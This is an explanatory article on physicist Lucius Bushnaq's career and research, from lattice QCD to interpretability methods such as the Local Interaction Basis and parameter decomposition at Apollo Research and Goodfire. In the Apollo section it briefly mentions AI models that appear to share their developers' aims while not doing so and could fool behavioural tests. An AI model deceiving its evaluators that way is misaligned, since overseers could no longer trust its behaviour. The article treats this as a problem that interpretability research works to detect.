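# Lucius Bushnaq: from lattice physics to interpretability research at Apollo Research and Goodfire

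## Lattice physics and the modularity project that led to AI safety

Lucius Bushnaq is a physicist who moved into AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Bushnaq works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Much of that work is about how to divide a network into pieces simple enough for a person to study.

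In 2021 and 2022, Bushnaq published research from Trinity College Dublin on lattice physics, which simulates quarks on a grid. In spring 2022, Bushnaq joined the sixth AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers carry out AI safety projects. Bushnaq wrote on the funding site Manifund that the project begun there continued for two more years, first on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Bushnaq later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Bushnaq's Effective Altruism Forum profile lists a physics PhD and the half-joking job title "AI Notkilleveryone researcher".

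A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome on. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, which determine what it computes. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once it is finished. The intermediate values the network produces while processing an input are its activations, which change with every input.

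Training sets the parameters automatically. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss landscape is a map on which each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill on this map and, with luck, ends in a deep valley. The resulting network does its job, but training provides no explanation of how, and the parameters, of which a large network has billions, look like noise to anyone who reads them.

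### Quarks on a grid

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons, pions and other particles. Its equations are too hard to solve on paper at the energies relevant inside a proton. Lattice physicists therefore replace space and time with a grid of points and use a supercomputer to generate random samples of the force field on it. A collection of these samples is called an ensemble, and averaging over it gives predictions with statistical error bars.

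*Implementing noise reduction techniques into the OpenQ∗D package* (2022), by Bushnaq, Campos and colleagues, reports a test of one idea for shrinking those error bars. Bushnaq had presented the work at the field's annual conference in July 2021. The most computationally demanding part of these calculations is the propagator, which describes how a quark gets from one grid point to another. Finding it exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix, the Dirac operator. Physicists instead solve the matrix equation for a few random sources and average the results, which adds noise. In a refinement called low-mode averaging, they first compute the lowest modes of the Dirac operator, the patterns that should contribute most to the answer, and use random sources only for the remainder.

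Computing those modes itself takes a lot of computation. The spatial Laplacian, a simpler and much smaller matrix, has modes that take less, and physicists already used them with great success to smooth quark fields, in a technique called distillation. (Mike Peardon, a co-author at Trinity, had led the 2009 work that introduced it.) That success might suggest that the lowest modes of the two operators largely overlap. If so, the Laplacian's modes could replace the others.

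The team tried this on two ensembles, each with 32 points in each spatial direction and 64 in time. The simulated pions had masses of 437 and 331 MeV, against roughly 140 MeV for a real charged pion. The results matched those of the standard method within the error bars, but there was no speedup. The quantity of interest splits into a part inside the space of the Laplacian modes, which the team could calculate without random noise, a part outside it, and a mixed part that connects the two. The mixed part is exactly zero with true Dirac modes, but it was not with Laplacian modes. On the 437 MeV ensemble, it stayed close in size to the noise-free part even at long distances, where the team needed it to fade. The noise-free part made up about half of the signal with 640 modes and still less than 80% with 1,280.

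Half would be a good share if the modes took no computer time. But each one requires another solution of the Dirac equation, and the same time could be spent on more random sources. If s is the noise-free share of the signal, N the number of modes and R the number of random sources, the method does at least as well as adding random sources only when 1 − s is at most 1/(N/R + 2). For 640 modes and 24 sources, that means a share above 96%. This threshold doesn't count the time needed to compute the Laplacian modes. The time spent keeping them orthogonal alone rose from 3.5 seconds per sample for 80 modes to about 1,140 seconds for 1,280. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the Laplacian and Dirac operators were too dissimilar for the substitution to be worthwhile, and expected the method to do worse on larger grids. They suggested that future attempts use operators that take account of a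 quark's spin, which the Laplacian ignores.

Bushnaq also took part in a larger effort by the RC∗ collaboration, a group from several European institutions that adds electromagnetism to simulations of quarks. The correction is small but necessary for predictions accurate to better than one per cent. In *First results on QCD+QED with C∗ boundary conditions*, Bushnaq, Campos and colleagues (2022) computed the masses of a range of particles on seven ensembles, two without electromagnetism and five with it. C∗ boundary conditions turn a particle into its antiparticle when it leaves through one side of the simulated box and re-enters through the other. This allows the simulation to include electrically charged particles without violating the basic principles of the theory. The up and down quarks were heavier than real ones to save computing time, so the masses served as a test of the method and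 were not yet predictions to compare with experiment. The authors are listed alphabetically, so Bushnaq's first position does not indicate his share of the work.

### The sixth AI Safety Camp

"AISC 6 was what got me into the field," Bushnaq later wrote. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, mentored the team, which also included Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin. Bushnaq has repeatedly credited the Long-Term Future Fund for the funding that followed, while McDougall (2022) credits the Centre for Effective Altruism in *Selection Theorems*, the index page for the team's posts.

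Bushnaq has since defended the camp in public and donated to it, giving €5,000 on hearing that it was not getting funding, and later $500 and then $5,000 towards its eleventh edition. One critic had argued that MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors, was now more prestigious and that the camp could not expect to attract the best people. The critic added that nearly all the papers credited to the camp dated from 2021 or earlier, and that the camp had itself commissioned the favourable study of its impact. Bushnaq replied that the two programmes serve different purposes, because established mentors are scarce and the camp was trying to find a structure that works without them. Bushnaq also said that the list held only eight papers going back to 2018, too few to show a decline, but agreed that an independent study would be better evidence.

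Speaking from personal experience, Bushnaq was firm that MATS could not have replaced the spring 2022 camp. Without the camp, Bushnaq thought, a job in AI safety would probably have come a year or more later, and might never have come. Four of the six people then on Apollo's interpretability team were also alumni. That is a high proportion, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have entered the field anyway. Bushnaq also noted that the 2022 camp seems to have been unusual in having many established mentors, so it was not quite the model under dispute. However, Bushnaq was surprised to find, on a quick reading, that later projects without such mentors looked no worse.

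### Why are evolved things modular?

The team took on a question from Wentworth, who had proposed a search for "selection theorems". Such a theorem would show that if a process such as evolution or training picks out systems that perform well in a certain kind of environment, those systems will have a certain internal structure. Modularity, the degree to which a system splits into parts that interact little with one another, seems to call for such a theorem. Animals have separate organs, such as the heart and the liver. Yet when researchers evolve small neural networks on a computer, by mutating candidates and keeping the best, they tend to get networks in which everything connects to everything. Larger networks trained by modern methods do apparently have some modular structure, and the team wanted to know where it comes from.

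A good answer could help interpretability, since people explain complicated things by breaking them into parts. The team also wondered whether an AI system's goals might sit in a separate module that people could find and modify. They sketched a scheme in which engineers would freeze that module while the rest of the system grew more capable, but they highly doubted it would work.

The leading explanation in the biological literature was modularly varying goals, the idea that environments change one aspect at a time (the temperature shifts but the terrain stays the same), which favours organisms that can adjust one part without changing the others. A 2005 paper by Kashtan and Alon had reported the effect in tiny evolved networks. Each network received an image four pixels wide and two high, which could contain a certain kind of pattern in its left half, its right half, both or neither. In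 one version of the task, the network had to detect whether there was a pattern on the left *and* the right. In the other, it had to detect whether there was one on the left *or* the right. Both tasks had the same two subgoals, detecting the left pattern and detecting the right one, and differed only in how they combined them. Kashtan and Alon switched between the tasks every few rounds of evolution. They reported that the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that joined the two signals, and that only the final part had to change at each switch.

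Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin tried to reproduce this and got tangled networks, whether or not the goal varied. Trying different mutation rates, population sizes and rules for selecting parents did not change the outcome. They had simplified the selection of parents and skipped a second experiment with logic circuits, so the replication was not exact. Still, an effect that is supposed to explain why organisms have organs should hold up under changes that small.

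On theoretical grounds, they had expected the opposite. They called a change of goal modular if a network that solves the old task perfectly could be turned into one that solves the new task by changing only one module. After such a change, a modular network should adapt faster because it has fewer parameters to search through. If the module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth of the dimensions. The team agreed with a reader who pointed out a flaw in this definition. A network often needs only a tenth of its parameters to do a task, and in that case any change of task counts as modular, because changing that tenth and leaving the rest alone is enough to solve the new task.

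The failed replication led them to a second gap. Some non-modular networks will, by chance, convert between "and" and "or" even faster than a modular one. Evolution selects for these networks if the same switch recurs thousands of times, but not if the goal changes only once. A 2013 study fitted this reading. It used the same image task with a fixed goal and a penalty on the number of connections, and produced modular networks that then adapted faster than non-modular ones to a single change of goal. The team therefore proposed drawing new combinations of the same subgoals at random and never repeating one, so that networks could not fine-tune to a particular switch. They also acknowledged that their setup might be unable to find modular solutions under any regime.

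This was one of many experiments on their list, and they published ten of them and invited others to run them. The plans included an image network that reads two handwritten digits and does arithmetic on them, a penalty on long connections to imitate how physical signals travel locally, and a test of whether modular solutions occupy broader valleys in the loss landscape than non-modular ones.

### Looking for the right definition

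All of these experiments require a measure of how modular a network is, and the team did not trust the one they had. The usual score, which comes from graph theory, is based on dividing the network into groups so that there are as many more connections inside the groups as possible than chance would produce. But connection strength is a poor measure of what passes between two neurons. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a neuron with many inputs may respond only to whether their sum is above zero. The team looked for the "true name" of modularity, using Wentworth's phrase for a mathematical definition that captures a concept well enough to work in cases nobody had in mind.

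They turned to information theory. The natural first candidate, mutual information, measures how many bits two parts of a network have in common, but not how many they exchange. A network could count the ducks in a picture and, by a separate route, count the shadows. Because ducks cast shadows, the two counts would share a lot of information even though neither part sends the other a signal. Subtracting the information that both parts could have derived from the input overcorrects. Everything inside a network follows from the input, so nothing would then count as communication between parts. Yet someone who receives the prime factors of a large number has learned something, even if they already had the number and could in principle have worked the factors out.

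The team gets around this by interfering with the network. They first run it on the training data and record how often a given part sends each of its possible signals. Then they run it again, replacing that part's signals with others drawn at the same frequencies but unrelated to the input, and measure how much the receiving part responds. To score the whole network, they divide it in two in every possible way, measure the exchange across each division, and compare the average with the smallest value.

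They had no proof that this was correct and had checked it only on a toy example with coin tosses. Checking every division of a network into two groups also takes too much computation, because a network of just 20 neurons has 524,287 such divisions and each needs its own runs. They suggested sampling the divisions instead. A more basic worry was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so groups of neurons may be the wrong pieces.

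### Broad valleys and independent features

That worry leads to the last post in the sequence, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, in which McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) looked for better pieces in the shape of the loss landscape. Other researchers were already interested in how broad the landscape's valleys, or basins, are. Training probably ends up in a broad basin more easily than a narrow one, and there was a hypothesis that networks in broad basins cope better with new data.

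When training has reached a perfect fit, the parameters are at the bottom of a basin, where the slope of the loss is zero. A small step δ away from that point therefore changes the loss only through curvature, by about ½ δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its eigenvectors are the main axes of the basin, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A small eigenvalue means the basin is broad in that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means it is flat, at least to this approximation.

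When the network fits the training data perfectly, the entry of the Hessian H for parameters j and k is, up to a factor that depends on the loss function, the sum over the training data of ∂f/∂Θⱼ times ∂f/∂Θₖ, where f is the network's output. McDougall and colleagues take the example f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x). The three derivatives are 1, x and cos(x), which are the features the network combines. The Hessian is therefore a table of how large the features are and how much they overlap on the training data. When the sum for two features is zero, the features are orthogonal, and McDougall and colleagues interpret orthogonal features as separate parts of the computation.

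An even smaller example shows where flat directions come from. Let f(x) = Θ₁x + Θ₂x, with data at x = −1, 0 and 1 and a loss of half the squared error. Every entry of H is then 2, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising Θ₁ and lowering Θ₂ by the same amount, which doesn't change the output because the output depends only on their sum. The network has two parameters but only one feature. In general, a network's basin is broader when it has fewer independent features relative to its number of parameters, and when those features are smaller. This freedom to change the parameters without changing what the network does is called degeneracy, and it became a main theme of Bushnaq's work at Apollo.

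In the comments, a reader called carboniferous_umbraculum objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number. Real networks usually have many outputs, so the curvature of the loss with respect to them is a matrix, which sits between the derivatives and cannot be factored out. The reader also found the example contrived, because its output is linear in the parameters, and suspected that the post had defined a "feature" as whatever appears in the derivative. Bushnaq conceded that the restriction to one output deserved a footnote, then asked whether any loss function used in practice mixes different outputs. If none did, the matrix would only give some outputs more weight than others. The reader decided that the objection about multiple outputs mattered less than it had first seemed.

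That was probably too hasty. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, mixes the outputs if they are defined as the raw scores the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The corrected formula, which keeps the matrix in its place, covers this case, so curvature is still linked to overlapping features, though in a messier way.

Bushnaq answered the more fundamental complaint, about features, by saying that a feature is a function from the network's input to the activation of some neuron or combination of neurons, and that in a deep network the derivatives show how earlier features end up affecting the output. Bushnaq granted that this holds only for very small changes to the parameters. Bushnaq also said that none of it was a derivation showing that this notion of independence is the right one, and called it "a suggestive hint". When another reader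 wondered whether the result might bear on how AI systems acquire human values, Bushnaq replied that any concrete claim of that kind was still a long way off.

The later forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes a period when everyone was keen on basin broadness as a measure of how well networks generalise, before the idea mostly went out of fashion. One difficulty with the approximation is that where an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian does not show how the loss behaves further out. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that links degeneracy to generalisation, exists largely to deal with such cases.

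Bushnaq had been more interested in the features than in breadth. The August post ends by proposing to work through a network one layer at a time, recording the activations over the training data and rewriting each layer in terms of directions that do not overlap. The connections between the new directions might then show which computations feed into which, as the connections between neurons had not. The team planned to try this on small networks, and at Apollo Bushnaq worked on the interaction basis, which grew out of this idea.

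## Interpretability research at Apollo Research

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, especially cases where a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) listed Bushnaq as a research scientist among the starting members when the organisation launched in May 2023. Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to fool any behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside the models too. Interpretability was not ready for that, so Apollo worked on it separately from its behavioural tests and hoped to combine the two later.

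Bushnaq and Dan Braun, Apollo's lead engineer, led the interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey, the chief strategy officer. In a 2023 hiring post, Apollo Research mentioned a new approach that it would not yet discuss in public. The approach had grown out of the modularity project. Bushnaq had worked on the theory and the method before anyone else joined, and Avery Griffin, from the camp team, helped write early versions of the code. Apollo kept its interpretability research private for six months because it feared the work would help others build more capable AI. Apollo Research (2024) wrote that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than expected.

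Bushnaq developed most of the theory for two papers that came out in May 2024. Jake Mendel looked for flaws in it with arguments and counterexamples, and led the writing of the first paper. Stefan Heimersheim wrote most of the second paper and ran its main experiments with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill. Braun led development of the final code and, with Goldowsky-Dill, got it to run on language models.

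### How spare parameters hide the algorithm

Suppose two neurons always carry the same value a, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂. It receives w₁a + w₂a = (w₁ + w₂)a. Weights of 1 and 1 give 2a, and so do 100 and −98. Only the sum of the weights matters, as in the small example from the basin post, so one direction in parameter space is free. Someone who reads the weights 100 and −98 might conclude that two strong influences oppose each other, when the network is only doubling a number. If the next layer has 500 neurons, each with its own pair of weights, this duplicate creates 500 free directions.

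In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue that degeneracy, where different weights produce the same outputs, is a central problem for reverse engineering. Duplicate neurons are a simple case of linear dependence, in which some activations in a layer are fixed combinations of others on all the training data. Degeneracy also arises when the final output never responds to some direction in a layer. Changing the weights that feed into that direction then has no effect, at least when the changes are small.

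Degeneracy can also come from the neurons' on-off behaviour. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If two ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, they act together as a linear operation whenever they are on. One can then mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights. A block of k such neurons gives up to k² free directions. Of these, k exist in any ReLU network, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones never changes the result. Bushnaq and colleagues did not expect these sources to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

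Bushnaq and colleagues used singular learning theory to count the parameters that matter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, each parameter that matters adds a squared term to the loss and the others add nothing. Then λ is half the number of parameters that matter, so they define the effective parameter count as 2λ. This definition also works in cases where the Hessian fails. For example, a loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, as if w were free, but λ is 1/4, so w counts as half a parameter.

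The standard theory needed two changes to describe the inside of a trained network. Networks that compute different functions can have the same training loss, so the paper instead measures how far a changed network's outputs move from the original's. The paper also keeps ε above zero, because training stops before removing all the noise from the algorithm. How large ε should be is an open question.

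The paper then offers a possible answer to the camp's question of why trained networks should be modular at all. Free directions can interfere with each other. With a loss of w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero on its own without raising the loss, but not both at once, so the two free directions count as only one. Free directions in modules that do not interact cannot interfere in this way, so they add up. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours degenerate solutions, so other things being equal it should favour modular ones.

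Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. It leaves out the freedom to change the connections between modules, and there could be far more non-modular solutions for training to find. The argument leads to a rule for measuring how separate two modules are, which adds up the strengths of independent connections on a logarithmic scale. If ε is one in a million, connections weaker than 0.001 don't count, and two connections of strength 0.01 count as much as one of 0.1.

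### The Local Interaction Basis

In the companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turn part of this theory into a method for describing each layer's activations with a new set of directions instead of individual neurons. They start at the last layer and work backwards. In each layer they use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. They drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to vary equally. Then they measure how strongly these directions affect the next layer, rotate them to line up with the strongest effects, and drop any that have no effect.

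In the example of the two equal neurons, PCA leaves a single direction that carries a, and the next layer connects to it only through w₁ + w₂, up to a scale factor. The method does not address neurons that switch on together.

The result is a graph whose nodes are the new directions and whose edges show how strongly each direction influences those in the next layer. The researchers hoped the graph would have few important edges and split into recognisable modules. They compared the method with plain PCA on two small networks and two language models.

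One of the small networks was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known to do this by combining waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers knew what to look for. In the middle layer, across five training runs, PCA kept about 14 directions with no apparent use, while the new method kept three, but the new directions were not consistently better at isolating single frequencies. The new method needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five runs, but it needed fewer across the other layer in only three. The modules matched the frequencies in a hand-picked run but did not do so reliably.

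The method did better on a small image classifier, where it needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer and every run. Keeping only 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms what later layers use the direction for, but the gain is not an achievement in itself because the change gives the network part of the answer.

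The new method brought little or no gain on language models. In GPT2-small, a model with 85 million parameters, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, but the same was true with PCA, and the new method's advantage was small and noisy. The four most important directions tracked a word's position in the text. The researchers could make little sense of most others. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses. They also found no evidence of modules. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new method gave consistently sparser graphs than PCA, but the researchers judged that even a similar improvement on GPT2-small would not be enough for their purposes.

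Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the problem was a basic assumption of the method, which cannot find more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. They had deliberately tested the simpler possibility, without superposition, first. Apollo Research called the results mostly negative but still thought the theory useful. It concluded that it had moved to large models before it understood the small ones.

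### The case against looking at activations alone

The most popular tool for handling superposition is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sharkey and Braun had worked on sparse autoencoders since 2022. In January 2025, Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai, also at Apollo, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that any method that decomposes a single layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations and miss the features of the model, the ones its computations use.

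One of their examples is a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If later layers use colour and shape separately, the network has colour features and shape features, and two of them are active for any object. But a sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries will learn one entry for each kind of object, because it is sparser to have only one active at a time. The activations alone don't show which description is right, because that depends on how later layers use them.

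Another example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². The network uses only one direction in the layer's activation space, the weighted sum that approximates x². The other nine are by-products, and the activations alone don't show which direction the network uses. A large network may run thousands of such calculations in overlapping sets of neurons. Each would leave by-products that seem related to some task, so a dictionary built from the activations could look interpretable and still be wrong. The activations can also contain patterns from the training data that the network never uses.

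Several readers thought the title went too far. One argued that sparse autoencoders are useful because people can understand what they find. If the dictionary contains "red square", the reader said, we have learned that the network represents red things and squares, even if it stores them separately. One of the authors replied that this defence applies equally to raw neurons, which describe the activations without any error. He added that if researchers have to study the later layers to work out the real features, they are doing all the work that the decomposition was meant to do. The reader answered that individual neurons are much harder to interpret, and that knowing a network's concepts but not their exact structure would already be amazing.

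That seems a fair answer if the aim is to find out roughly what a model represents, but it helps less with working out the algorithm. Others suggested checking features by changing them and watching the output, but a direction merely close to the true one could pass this test. Studying the parameters instead raises a different problem. Even someone who fully understands the parameters of a classifier that separates A from B cannot tell whether it is safe without data that shows what A and B are.

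The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument. Their examples show how the method can fail but not how often it does in practice. Information about later layers is not enough by itself, since the Local Interaction Basis used it and still failed on language models. Their most ambitious suggestion was to skip the activations and divide the parameters into circuits directly, which Apollo was already trying to do.

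### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) had announced this project in December, after six months of work, under the name Sparse Parameter Decomposition. (Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a later method, has the same initials.) The team now used only toy models built to test particular choices in the method. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) published the method in January as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Braun, Bushnaq and Heimersheim were the core contributors, and Mendel and Sharkey were co-authors.

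Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism spread over neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that one vector in parameter space holds this mechanism. Changing the parameters along this vector changes the output on text that calls for the fact, but one could remove the vector without affecting the output on any other text. This is also a form of degeneracy, assessed for each input separately.

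APD looks for such vectors by writing the network's parameters θ* as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, each with as many entries as θ*. The network stays fixed while training adjusts the components to meet three requirements, each with its own loss.

- **Faithful.** The components must add up to the original parameters. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of all the components. This rules out a different network that happens to behave in the same way.
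- **Minimal.** As few components as possible should be needed for any one input. Trying every combination would take too long, since 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations. APD instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, which is its attribution. It keeps only the components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the resulting network on the same input. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
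- **Simple.** Each component should involve as little machinery as possible. The measure is rank, the number of independent directions through which a matrix passes information. A rank-one matrix responds to one pattern and produces one pattern. Rank changes in whole steps, which gradient-based training cannot follow, so the loss adds up the strengths of these directions (the singular values), each raised to a power between 0 and 1.

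Dropping any of these requirements would allow a useless answer. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and keeps only one component active, but that component is not simple. Cutting the network into tiny pieces makes each piece simple, but then a single input needs a great many of them. A known problem with sparse autoencoders is that they can keep splitting features into finer ones as the dictionary grows. Faithfulness prevents this in APD because the components must add up to the original parameters.

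The researchers first tried APD on a well-known toy model of superposition, which compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Only a few inputs are active at a time, so the network can represent them in overlapping directions. The natural decomposition has one component for each input, consisting of that input's column in the weight matrix. Standard matrix methods could find at most two components, but APD found all five. The components pointed in nearly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but they were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that the shrinkage came from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses.

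They built the next toy model themselves. It has 100 inputs and has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each one with only 50 neurons, so every neuron has to contribute to several results. They called this compressed computation. The researchers gave APD 130 components, because some always stop being used during training, and it found one for each of the 100 functions. To check these, they removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if the component for the active input remained, but became much worse if it was removed. But some components also helped compute the result for a second input. Splitting the neurons between two layers gave similar results, though more components covered two functions.

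Later work cast doubt on what these networks were computing. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), a team supervised by Heimersheim examined the single-layer model. The model represents each input as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons can reduce the error by cancelling some of this leakage, without computing any extra ReLU functions. The team found that the model's advantage over one that handles only 50 functions grew with the amount of leakage and disappeared without it.

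Braun and colleagues had suspected that their model might not be a true case of computation in superposition, so they gave it a different name. APD's components still match how the neurons contribute to each output, but it is no longer clear that the method should find 100 separate ReLU computations. The two-layer version uses the same kind of random directions, so the doubt probably applies there too. It does not affect the five-input model, whose mechanisms can be read off the weights.

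APD also needed too many computing resources for real networks. Every component is as large as the network, and in the worst case the number of components grows with the number of parameters, so memory use grows with the square of the network's size. For GPT2-small, that would be about 7 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Braun and colleagues replied that low-rank components would take much less space, and that training sparse autoencoders on every layer and then working out the connections between them might need even more computing resources than APD.

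The method often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. The five-input model was especially fragile and worked only after the researchers changed how they calculated attributions, which did not help elsewhere. Larger toy models caused fewer problems, perhaps because their inputs interfered less with one another. The gradients may also have caused problems, since they only estimate the effect of removing a component and can be badly wrong. Among other remedies, the paper suggests learning, for each input, how much of each component can be removed.

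## Parameter decomposition at Goodfire

Bushnaq moved from Apollo to Goodfire between April and June 2025, as did Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2 April 2025) still listed Bushnaq and Sharkey as affiliated with Apollo. Sharkey had left Apollo by 3 June, according to the host of the AXRP podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Later that month, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a paper from Goodfire. They noted in a footnote that Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo.

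Goodfire publishes fundamental and applied research on interpretability. The applied work includes a tool for detecting personal information, deployed with the Japanese company Rakuten, and a study of how Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, represents the tree of life.

The April paper, led by the independent researcher Brianna Chrisman, describes a method related to APD called local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). Like APD, it looks for directions in parameter space that matter for only some inputs, but it splits up gradients instead of the parameters. For each input, Chrisman and colleagues pick another input at random and calculate how a small change to each parameter would move the first input's output towards or away from the second's. They then train a set of directions so that a few of them can reconstruct this gradient for any pair of inputs.

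L3D found one direction for each input in the toy model that compresses five inputs into two dimensions. Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention layer of a small story-writing model into 100 directions. One affected the prediction of "a" after "Once upon", and another affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". They picked these examples by hand, but they found most of the other directions fairly easy to interpret too. The reconstruction error was 40%, possibly because 100 directions were too few.

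A gradient describes only very small changes to the parameters. Chrisman and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that gradients predict the effects of larger changes so well, and doubted that this holds for every circuit. APD's attributions had the same weakness. The June paper avoids it by removing parts of the network and checking whether the output changes.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

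*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces APD's network-sized components with much smaller pieces. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern, v, in the activations that reach it and outputs one pattern, u, to the next step. For a 768 × 768 matrix, u and v together contain 1,536 numbers, while a full-sized component would contain 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows SPD to separate mechanisms in superposition.

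On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. It indicates how far one can shrink the subcomponent without changing the network's output. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so a tiny extra network learns to predict it from how strongly the input activates the subcomponent. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

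where r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If g = 0, then m = r, so the subcomponent may disappear, shrink by any amount or stay whole. If g = 0.3, then m = 0.3 + 0.7r, which lies between 0.3 and 1. For example, r = 0.5 keeps 65% of the subcomponent. If g = 1, then m = 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays intact.

The masked network has to produce the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. If the network doesn't need a subcomponent, its g can fall to zero without affecting the output. Otherwise, a low g lets the masks weaken the subcomponent, which changes the output, and training pushes g back up. As in APD, the subcomponents must also add up to the original matrix.

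Removing all the seemingly unimportant subcomponents at once can miss some that matter, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the answer. Random masks usually shrink the two by different amounts, so the output changes. Stefan Heimersheim had suggested training on an early version of this random-mask test, which the team had previously used only to check its results.

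On the model with five inputs and two dimensions, SPD's subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and were less than 1% too short, compared with about 11% for APD's. The shrinkage was probably smaller because SPD penalises g rather than the size of the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues then added to this model a two-by-two matrix that passes its input on unchanged, to test whether SPD avoids the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix but used only two, the smallest number that can add up to it. APD could not find the correct decomposition of this model.

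SPD also led the team to revise one of APD's results. In the compressed computation model, both methods divide the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one for each input. APD had divided the outgoing weights into 100 pieces as well, but SPD found 50 that were nearly always active together, which suggests the outgoing weights work as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's error to a setting that required them to guess how many components each input would use.

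SPD doesn't need that guess, but the strength of the penalty on g still matters. If it is too strong, the outgoing matrix splits into about 100 pieces again. The masked network also matches the original less closely in that case, which is a reason to prefer the answer with 50 pieces. SPD also worked on a three-layer version of the model that had been too difficult for APD, although the results for the deeper models depended on the random starting values.

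### Memorisation and curvature

SPD had so far worked only on toy models. In October 2025, Bushnaq co-authored *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025), which used a cruder method than SPD to divide the weights of a full-sized language model. Like the 2022 basin post, the paper was about the curvature of the loss.

Earlier research had found that the loss is sharply curved around examples that a model has memorised. But each memorised example depends on its own directions in parameter space, so averaging over many examples makes these directions look nearly flat, while directions shared by many inputs stay curved. Merullo and colleagues therefore divided weight matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into rank-one pieces and deleted those with the lowest average curvature.

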